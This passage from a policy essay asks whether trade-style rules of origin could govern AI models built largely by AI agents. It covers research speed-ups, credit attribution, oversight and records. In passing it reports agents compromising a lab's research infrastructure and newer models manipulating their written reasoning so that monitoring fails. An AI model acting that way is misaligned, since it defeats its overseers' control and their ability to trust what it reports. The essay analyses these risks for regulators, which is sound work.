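1 − 1 ÷ *k*,

which is 50% when *k* is 2 and about 38% when *k* is 1.6. This is the closest existing counterpart to a rule of origin based on causes. It applies to a company's pace of progress over many months, though, and wouldn't show whether any particular model was AI-made.

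### From more code to faster progress

The gap between AI's visible output and its effect on progress can be very large. Brinsa cites METR's account of staff polls in which employees said, on average, that the most capable internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work in October. They voted with emoji reactions in Slack, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. Even if the result were accurate, models could be improving only twice as fast.

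An example with invented round numbers shows how a large gain shrinks.

1. Developers produce eight times as much code. If coding has a weight of one third in research work and nothing else speeds up, research labour rises by a factor of 8^(1/3), which is 2.
2. Researchers also need computing for experiments. If labour and experiment computing matter equally, and computing stays fixed, new methods arrive 2^(1/2), or 1.41, times as fast.
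3. Models also improve because training runs grow. If better methods normally supply half of all progress and larger runs supply the rest at their old pace, total progress is ½ × 1.41 + ½, or about 1.21 times as fast.

An eightfold rise in code has become a 21% rise in the pace of progress.

The factor of 2 in the first step is cautious. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing about Anthropic's eightfold increase in code, agrees that it doesn't mean eight times as much research. But if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone more than double researchers' effective output in every model Kwa considers. Others at METR disagree with that analysis, and Anthropic's own warning about lines of code suggests that the new code may well not be as good.

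Cotra works in the opposite direction, starting from a doubling of overall progress. If better methods normally supply half of all progress, they would have to arrive three times as fast, since ½ × 3 + ½ = 2. If labour and experiment computing matter equally, that takes nine times as much labour (3²). She puts the increase at roughly four to nine times, to allow for uncertainty about the speedup and AI's part in it. She then raises this to perhaps ten, because faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner.

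A tenfold increase in this sense is more than a tenfold increase in staff. Cotra compares it to giving each researcher ten days, including time to think and read, for every day that passes in the rest of the world. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses a similar definition for an earlier claim of a fourfold gain. For that claim to hold, AI would have to be as useful to Anthropic as having its technical staff work four times as many hours without AI, at the same hourly productivity. The author thought a gain that large was very unlikely. METR's later results make large gains more plausible, but they don't measure researchers' labour directly.

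Some acceleration may occur without people or agents doing more work. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that progress also became easier, for example because of reinforcement learning. A newly discovered method can make each hour of research more productive for people and agents alike. Whether an agent or a person discovered the method, some of what others later achieve with it depends on that discovery. An attribution rule would need to specify how long to keep crediting the discoverer.

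People worried about AI self-improvement care most about whether these gains lead to further gains. Cunningham and colleagues call progress a "self-sustaining acceleration" if better AI can keep speeding it up without more staff or computing. They estimate that this requires each one-point rise in the Epoch index to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9%, and they think the figure has been rising. A shortage of human labour, data or computing for experiments could weaken the effect.

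That 15% threshold does not necessarily indicate who did most of the work. AI could do 95% of a company's research and stay below the threshold if each better model improved research only slightly. It could do 30% and exceed the threshold if each new model were much better at the few tasks that delayed everyone.

### The case against percentages

Mathematicians have begun to face the same question about proofs they write with AI. In *From Formulation to Articulation*, Tian and Narayanan (2026) consider whether researchers in information theory should state what percentage of a result came from AI. They think the number would be extremely hard to work out and unnecessary. Time spent, amount of text, number of proof steps, originality and importance can each give a different percentage, and some of these measures are highly subjective.

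Contributions can also depend on one another. A person may reduce a hard problem to a simpler one, which lets an AI prove a lemma (a smaller result used in a larger proof) that the person needs to finish. The lemma might be half a page long and still remove the main obstacle. This is like Model B when both stages are necessary, except that the contributions alternate and would be even harder to separate.

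Tian and Narayanan prefer to describe what people and AI each did. They classify the stages of research separately, including who formulated the problem and how AI helped to solve it. For example, a person may have set the question, AI may have changed it in an important way, or AI may have proposed it when given only a broad subject.

A similar description of Model B might record that people chose the project, agents led post-training, and 16 points appeared during that stage, which would be more informative than 40% or 80%. But Tian and Narayanan want to help readers understand research, and they explicitly leave aside how to divide credit. A regulator, however, has to decide whether the developer may use the model. It could restrict certain kinds of AI contribution instead of using a percentage, but it would then have to choose those kinds and deal with the mixed cases that make every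 process rule hard to apply.

### Whether origin matters to danger

A more basic objection to all these tests is that a model's abilities depend on its weights, the computing available to run it, and the tools it can use, not on who made it. If a human team and a group of agents produced identical weights, the two models would be equally able to design a weapon or break into a computer, given the same computing and tools. A regulator worried about either danger should test the model and ignore its history.

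A large AI contribution does not necessarily make a model dangerous, and a human-made model could be more dangerous than one made largely by AI. This is a strong objection to using origin in rules about releasing a model. METR's review supports it, because METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but also thought the models had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold.

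The objection is weaker when the concern is how quickly more capable models will follow. Two identical models could come from companies that differ greatly in how fast they can build a successor, and testing the models wouldn't reveal that difference. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company's argument for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially, and so add to the risk, before automating all of it. Even here, a regulator mainly needs to know the pace of progress and how strongly AI affects it, rather than the origin of each model.

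Supporters of an origin rule can reply that origin may be a sign of lost oversight. If agents produce work faster than people can understand it, mistakes or deliberate sabotage could pass into a new model unnoticed. *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a 2025 workshop held by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a concern that increasingly automated research could make it harder for people to understand and control AI. It also notes that others see AI research tools as an ordinary extension of existing software.

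Some evidence supports the reply, since human attention has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. It is therefore reasonable to ask whether anyone is checking the work when the AI share is high, but the share doesn't measure how much checking happens.

Suppose a company's staff write 50 code changes a day and can carefully review 200 changes from agents. The agents produce 150 a day in January and 600 in June.

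| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' changes per day | 150 | 600 |
| AI share of all changes | 75% | 92% |
| Agents' changes that staff can review | 100% | 33% |

The AI share rises by 17 percentage points, while the share of agents' work that staff can review falls by two thirds. If agents then doubled their output again, the AI share would rise only to 96%, but staff could review one change in six. The AI share can't exceed 100%, so it becomes less informative when unchecked work is growing fastest.

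Origin is also a poor sign of oversight for the invented models. AI agents led Model B's post-training, but its developer might have had people inspect every training task and scoring rule before the run. Model C's human team might not have read any of the AI-written text it used. Model B would then have had better oversight, even though a rule based on who led the training would classify it as AI-made and Model C as human-made.

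Tian and Narayanan keep origin and verification separate for this reason. An AI-written proof is still AI-written after a person checks it, but readers have more reason to trust it. They also count checking by a proof assistant, a program that verifies each logical step, as verification, so the person doesn't always have to follow every line. Model training has no equally complete check. A model can pass every test its developers thought of and still behave badly in a situation they didn't consider.

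A regulator worried about oversight would therefore do better to ask what people and independent tests had checked and what they found. Origin could still help the regulator decide which stages to ask about. If AI led an important stage of training, the developer might have to show how it checked that stage before using the model for further research. Model B's developer would then need to provide evidence about its post-training, and Model A's developer about the code its agents wrote. The rule would not apply to Model C unless it also covered AI-written training text, even though unread text may be the least supervised part of any of the three models.

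## Proof, records and avoidance

Any limit based on AI content or human oversight would depend on what a developer could prove about its own work. Customs officials have a similar problem because they don't see the goods being made. They rely on signed statements from several companies, a right to inspect, and penalties for false statements.

### How an exporter proves origin

Suppose a Mexican factory sells bicycles to an American importer, who claims the lower USMCA tariff. The importer, the exporter or the manufacturer has to certify that the bicycles qualify. The certificate has no set form, but it must contain nine pieces of information, including the tariff code, the origin rule the bicycles meet and the certifier's name. One certificate can cover a year of identical shipments.

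The factory doesn't know where the steel in its gears came from, so it asks the gear maker for a written declaration. The gear maker may need one from a steel mill. The importer and whoever signed the certificate must keep the supporting records for at least five years.

During that time customs officers can send questions, demand documents or visit the factory. If the company refuses or has no records, the officers can deny the lower tariff. They can also compare its answers with evidence it doesn't control, such as the gear maker's invoices and the shipping company's records. If a factory claims to weld 10,000 frames a month, they can check whether it has enough welders and steel to do so.

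Under American law, the maximum penalty for a false statement depends on how blameworthy the company was. If a company underpays duty by $50,000 on a $1 million shipment as a result, the penalty can reach $100,000 for negligence, $200,000 for gross negligence and the full value of the goods for fraud. A company that reports its own mistake before an investigation starts usually pays much less. An advance ruling doesn't protect a company that gave false facts in its application.

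Rival companies also help enforce the rules, because they have a financial reason to complain and know roughly what honestly declared goods should cost. Under the Enforce and Protect Act, an American manufacturer can accuse an importer of evading anti-dumping duties, and officials normally have 300 days to decide the case.

When proof is missing and nobody has lied, the importer pays the ordinary tariff and the bicycles still enter the country. Because this consequence is mild, officials can insist on good records without putting many honest companies out of business.

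### How companies respond

Origin rules change what companies buy. If a Mexican factory uses Asian fabric in a jacket, it may save a few dollars on the fabric but lose a larger tariff saving when it sells the jacket in the United States. The factory then has a reason to buy the more expensive American fabric.

Conconi, García-Santana and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *From Final Goods to Inputs*. They recorded which inputs each NAFTA origin rule discouraged manufacturers from buying outside North America. They then compared the growth of Mexican imports between 1991 and 2003 for inputs that many rules affected and inputs that few did, and for imports from the United States and Canada and imports from elsewhere. The rules cut the growth of affected imports from outside North America, relative to imports from NAFTA partners, by around 30 percentage points.

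The double comparison helps rule out other explanations. A general boom in Mexican manufacturing would have raised imports from everywhere, and cheaper shipping from Texas would have raised imports of affected and unaffected inputs alike. Mexican companies also had little chance to shape most of the rules, because NAFTA took them from an earlier agreement between the United States and Canada. The result is good evidence that a rule about finished goods can change purchases several steps earlier in the supply chain.

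Some exporters decide that the lower tariff isn't worth the trouble. Anson, Cadot and colleagues (2005) estimated in *Rules of Origin in North-South Preferential Trading Arrangements* that complying with NAFTA's rules cost Mexican exporters an average of about 6% of the value of their goods, while the tariff saving averaged only 4%. Paperwork and other administrative costs came to about 1.9% of the goods' value, or 47% of the saving, and changes to production made up the rest of the 6%. Plenty of exporters had lower costs or larger savings than these averages, but for many products it was cheaper to pay the tariff.

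An AI developer would make the same calculation. If proving that a model was human-made cost $60 million, and the AI-made label caused a delay that cost $40 million, the developer would accept the label. A regulator could then see more models labelled AI-made even though companies had not changed how they built them.

Harley-Davidson tried the more drastic response of moving production abroad. In June 2018 the EU answered American tariffs on steel and aluminium with an extra 25% duty on American motorcycles, raising the total from 6% to 31%. Three days after the duty took effect, the company told investors it would make motorcycles for European customers outside the United States to avoid the cost. It chose its factory in Thailand, and Belgian customs officials agreed in 2019 that the motorcycles would count as Thai.

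The European Commission made Belgium withdraw those decisions, and in November 2024 the EU Court of Justice dismissed Harley-Davidson's final appeal. The factory and the work were real, but the EU courts held that moving production mainly to avoid a trade measure isn't economically justified. Once the facts suggest avoidance, the company has to show that it had another main reason, which Harley-Davidson's statement to investors made very hard.

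A test of purpose wouldn't carry over well to AI. Suppose a law counts a model as human-made only if people led its post-training. One company replaces its agents with 200 researchers, while another tells a manager to approve whatever the agents propose. Both want to avoid the AI-made label, so both models would fail the test, even though the first company did what the legislators hoped for. An AI rule would have to depend on whether the work really changed, regardless of motive.

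In *transshipment*, a company sends goods through a third country, often with little or no further work, and declares them as products of that country. An American executive order of July 2025 set a 40% duty on goods that officials found to have been transshipped to avoid the new country-by-country tariffs. It didn't define transshipment, so companies with Chinese parts in Vietnamese factories couldn't tell how much processing was enough to avoid the duty. In February 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law behind those tariffs doesn't authorise tariffs, and the 40% duty ended along with them. The ordinary penalties for false origin claims come from an older customs law and still apply.

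AI-written text is easy to transship. A developer might pay a supplier for exercises written by people, but the supplier's contractors might get them from a chatbot. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that 33–46% of the crowd workers they hired for a summarising task had used a language model. It was a small study of one task, but chatbots were much weaker in 2023, and the temptation to use them has presumably grown.

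### The records a laboratory has

AI companies already produce more detailed records than most factories do. The table shows how far these records could replace the evidence that customs officers use.

| Evidence in trade | Closest counterpart in a laboratory | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Production records | Logs of what agents did | The company controls them |
| Parts list | Code history and list of training data | Leaves out ideas and advice |
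| Fuel and material bills | Records of chip use | Show how much computing, not whose decisions |
| Supplier's declaration | Statement from a seller of training text | Buyer and seller both want the text to count as human |
| Inspection of the goods | Tests of the finished model | Can't show who designed the training |
| Border check | None | A company can use a model without releasing it |

For Model A, a code history would probably show which changes came from agents, because agents usually work through accounts that a company can identify. But an engineer can commit an agent's code under their own name, or implement an idea that an agent suggested. Complete agent logs would help to identify these cases.

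A regulator could make logs harder to alter unnoticed by having the company deposit a digital fingerprint of them every day. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and even a small change to the file produces a different code. If the company edited the logs a year later, they would no longer match the deposited fingerprint. The fingerprint wouldn't reveal conversations that the company had never logged.

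Companies monitor an agent partly by reading its "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out as it works, but this log is also becoming less informative. In *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Kahn (2026) reports a warning from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that the company can rely on it less and less. Its newest models can manipulate their written reasoning and can complete some complex tasks without any. This matters less for origin than for safety, because an inspector can see that an agent wrote a training program without knowing why it did so. It matters more for origin if the rule depends on who led a decision, since the inspector may then need to know whether a person's suggestion changed the agent's plan.

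Chip records are the hardest to fake. Wheatley reports that when Anthropic began publishing figures on how it divides its computing power, it called compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Chips are expensive physical objects that use a lot of electricity, and a company that rents them receives bills from another company. That makes the cloud provider the nearest thing AI has to an independent supplier, although some of the largest providers also invest in their customers.

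An inspector could try to account for a laboratory's chip time the way one checks the fibre entering a spinning mill against the yarn leaving it. If training and experiments account for nearly all of the chip time, agents can't have used more than what is left. But agents need little chip time. They made up $50 million of the $850 million that Model A's developer spent on computing, or about 6%, so an audit with a 10% margin of error could miss every agent that worked on the model.

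Rivals can't do much to help either. A bicycle maker can buy a competitor's bicycle and take it apart, but no competitor can see who chose the experiments behind Model A. Employees do know, so protecting whistleblowers might be more useful to a regulator than certificates.

### What outside reviewers have been able to check

Anthropic accepts in *When AI builds itself* that evidence has to come from inside companies, because public benchmarks can measure what models are able to do but not how much they speed up AI development. So far, companies have chosen most of this inside evidence and done much of the measuring. Anthropic's automation index relies on ratings by its own Claude models. OpenAI also uses an AI classifier to judge whether its agents succeeded, leaves out cases with an uncertain outcome, and doesn't capture all of its staff's use of agents. These choices are reasonable for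 an early research project, but they wouldn't meet the standard of proof that a customs officer expects from an exporter.

Small choices can matter when there is little evidence. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on a survey of staff about how they used its model. METR reviewed the report and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. It also criticised the survey's small sample and wording. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model automating research was very low, but it based this mainly on other evidence and thought the evidence in the report was inadequate.

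METR could examine the survey closely because it had more than the published report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists a confidential supplement with an internal review of the report, some results from monitoring for signs of acceleration, and the survey questions. Outsiders also learned from METR how the private and public versions of Anthropic's August report differed.

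METR's later study of acceleration at Anthropic went further, but METR faced stricter limits on what it could publish. Lorica notes that METR didn't have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems. Anthropic also had the right to remove any non-public information from the published assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that material had been removed and whether its findings depended on that material. It could state its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

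Redaction isn't always such a problem. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot review of whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' wishes. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought. Except where the report notes otherwise, they held back nothing else important to its conclusions. This is probably because evidence that an agent misbehaved doesn't usually teach a competitor how to train a better model. Evidence about why research sped up may, and an origin rule would need mostly that kind of evidence.

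Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to protect confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. This reason is partly commercial, but it also has a safety argument, since publishing a better training method would speed up the whole industry. OpenAI likewise says it has to balance openness against security and protecting proprietary information.

Liam Byrne, who chairs a committee of the British Parliament, asked Anthropic for the full METR report in late November 2026. The company refused on 4 December. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's British and Irish business, wrote on the company's behalf that it broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but couldn't share the missing material even with the committee. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's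 work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

Byrne (2026), in a reply with the same title, asked the same day for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne argued that a good reason for withholding information from the public doesn't justify withholding it from a committee that can protect it. Customs law supports that argument, since the USMCA lets a manufacturer send its costs, which are also trade secrets, directly to customs officials without showing them to the importer. A parliamentary committee is more political than a customs office, so Anthropic may worry more about leaks, but a regulator with professional inspectors and penalties for disclosure could meet most of that concern.

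In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it will embed evaluators from several independent organisations and give them access to internal processes, systems and data comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measures such as the automation index. British excise officers once worked on similar terms at whisky distilleries, where they held one of the two keys to each warehouse so that nobody could remove a cask without them.

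The excise officer worked for the government, however, and the distiller couldn't end the arrangement. Embedded evaluators would be there at the company's invitation. They could still catch mistakes like the miscounted survey answer, and they might notice when staff relabelled a task to lower AI's share. But a legal rule would need inspectors who kept their access after an unwelcome finding. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants something closer to that. Kahn reports that he favours making the companies' voluntary safety frameworks mandatory, with outside auditors, government agencies and international bodies enforcing them.

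### When OpenAI restricted one class of model

OpenAI's actions in the summer of 2026 are an unusually clear example of how a laboratory reacts when one kind of work becomes harder. On 20 July, after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI tightened the controls on its training systems. On 7 August, early evidence suggested that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and the company required staff to run Astra only in higher-security research environments.

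OpenAI then tracked how its researchers divided their chips for reinforcement learning. Over the following week, the allocation for models in Astra's class fell by a further 59.2%. The allocation for other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the decline.

A rise of 17.2% can offset most of a fall of 59.2% because the other models started with more chips. If *a* is Astra's earlier allocation and *b* is the allocation for the others, then

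0.172 × *b* = 0.85 × 0.592 × *a*,

so *b* is about 2.9 times *a*. The table sets the earlier total at 100.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 25.5 | 10.4 |
| Other models | 74.5 | 87.3 |
| **Total** | **100** | **97.7** |

Astra lost more than half of its chips, but total use in these workloads fell by only about 2%. OpenAI calls the pattern "consistent with substitution" and says researchers also described finding other uses for chips they could no longer use on Astra. It concludes more generally that controls on one kind of work will shift computing power to another, because chips remain valuable.

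The figures cover one week, one company and one type of training. OpenAI can't rule out that some of the other work would have grown anyway. The starting point was also unusual, since most of Astra's chip time between 20 July and 6 August had gone to testing safety and security improvements. Researchers were following a security rule and doing work that it allowed, not trying to evade anything.

A laboratory can switch quickly. OpenAI's researchers moved most of the freed computing power within a week, while the Mexican factories in the NAFTA study had years to find new suppliers. If a law barred a company from using its newest model in research, its staff could probably turn to last year's model just as quickly. The company's records would then show full compliance, but research might slow by much less than legislators expected.

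The chip figures don't show how much progress the switch preserved. An hour of training on a weaker model may teach researchers less about the next frontier model than an hour on a stronger one, or almost as much. The figures also don't show whether people or agents directed the new work. A limit on AI self-improvement would be working well if researchers replaced barred agents with their own judgement, but badly if they replaced them with slightly weaker agents. To assess both the progress and who directed the work, a regulator would need records from before and after the limit took effect, which is a good reason to start collecting them before any limit exists.

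### Who should have to prove it

The developer should bear the burden of proof, because it has the logs and decides whether to keep them. An outsider who had to prove that agents led a stage of training would almost never succeed without the developer's help. If models were presumed to be human-made, a developer would even benefit from keeping poor records, since missing logs couldn't count against it.

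The opposite default, under which a model counts as AI-made unless its developer proves otherwise, would reverse that incentive. It could also greatly increase a model's measured AI content. Suppose a regulator measures AI content by cost, with a limit of 25%, and Model A's records don't show whether people or agents designed its experiments. The regulator would then count the $200 million of experiment computing as well as the $50 million spent on agents, raising the model's AI content from 5% to exactly 25%. One more unrecorded expense would put it over the limit, even if people had designed every experiment.

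Model C's small team knows that an earlier model wrote 70% of its training text, but if the other 30% came from the open web, the team can't prove that people wrote it. A large company could pay for text with documented authors. The default would therefore be hardest on small developers and on anyone who relied on older public data. Neither group is the main concern of people worried about self-improvement.

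Companies would also start producing evidence of human involvement. Managers could hold a recorded meeting before every training run and sign a statement that they had considered the alternatives, but only some of these meetings would improve oversight. An inspector could look for cases where people rejected or changed an agent's plan. However, a good plan may not need changing, and a company that knew about this check could reject a few plans just to pass it.

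American anti-dumping law has a less severe default. When a company leaves a gap in its records, officials fill it with the best information available. They may choose information unfavourable to the company only if the company failed to cooperate to the best of its ability. A regulator could treat Model A's experiments the same way. If the developer had tried to keep records, the regulator might estimate the missing share from similar projects. It would count all $200 million as AI work only if the developer had deleted its logs or refused an inspection.

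The strictness of the default should also depend on the label's consequences. Customs officers can safely treat an undocumented bicycle as foreign because its importer merely pays the ordinary tariff. A strict default would also be reasonable if "AI-made" meant that a company had to register the model and submit to a closer review, because a mistake would only create some delay and paperwork. But if the label barred the company from using the model at all, a missing log could waste a billion-dollar training run, and courts would probably demand much stronger proof from the regulator.
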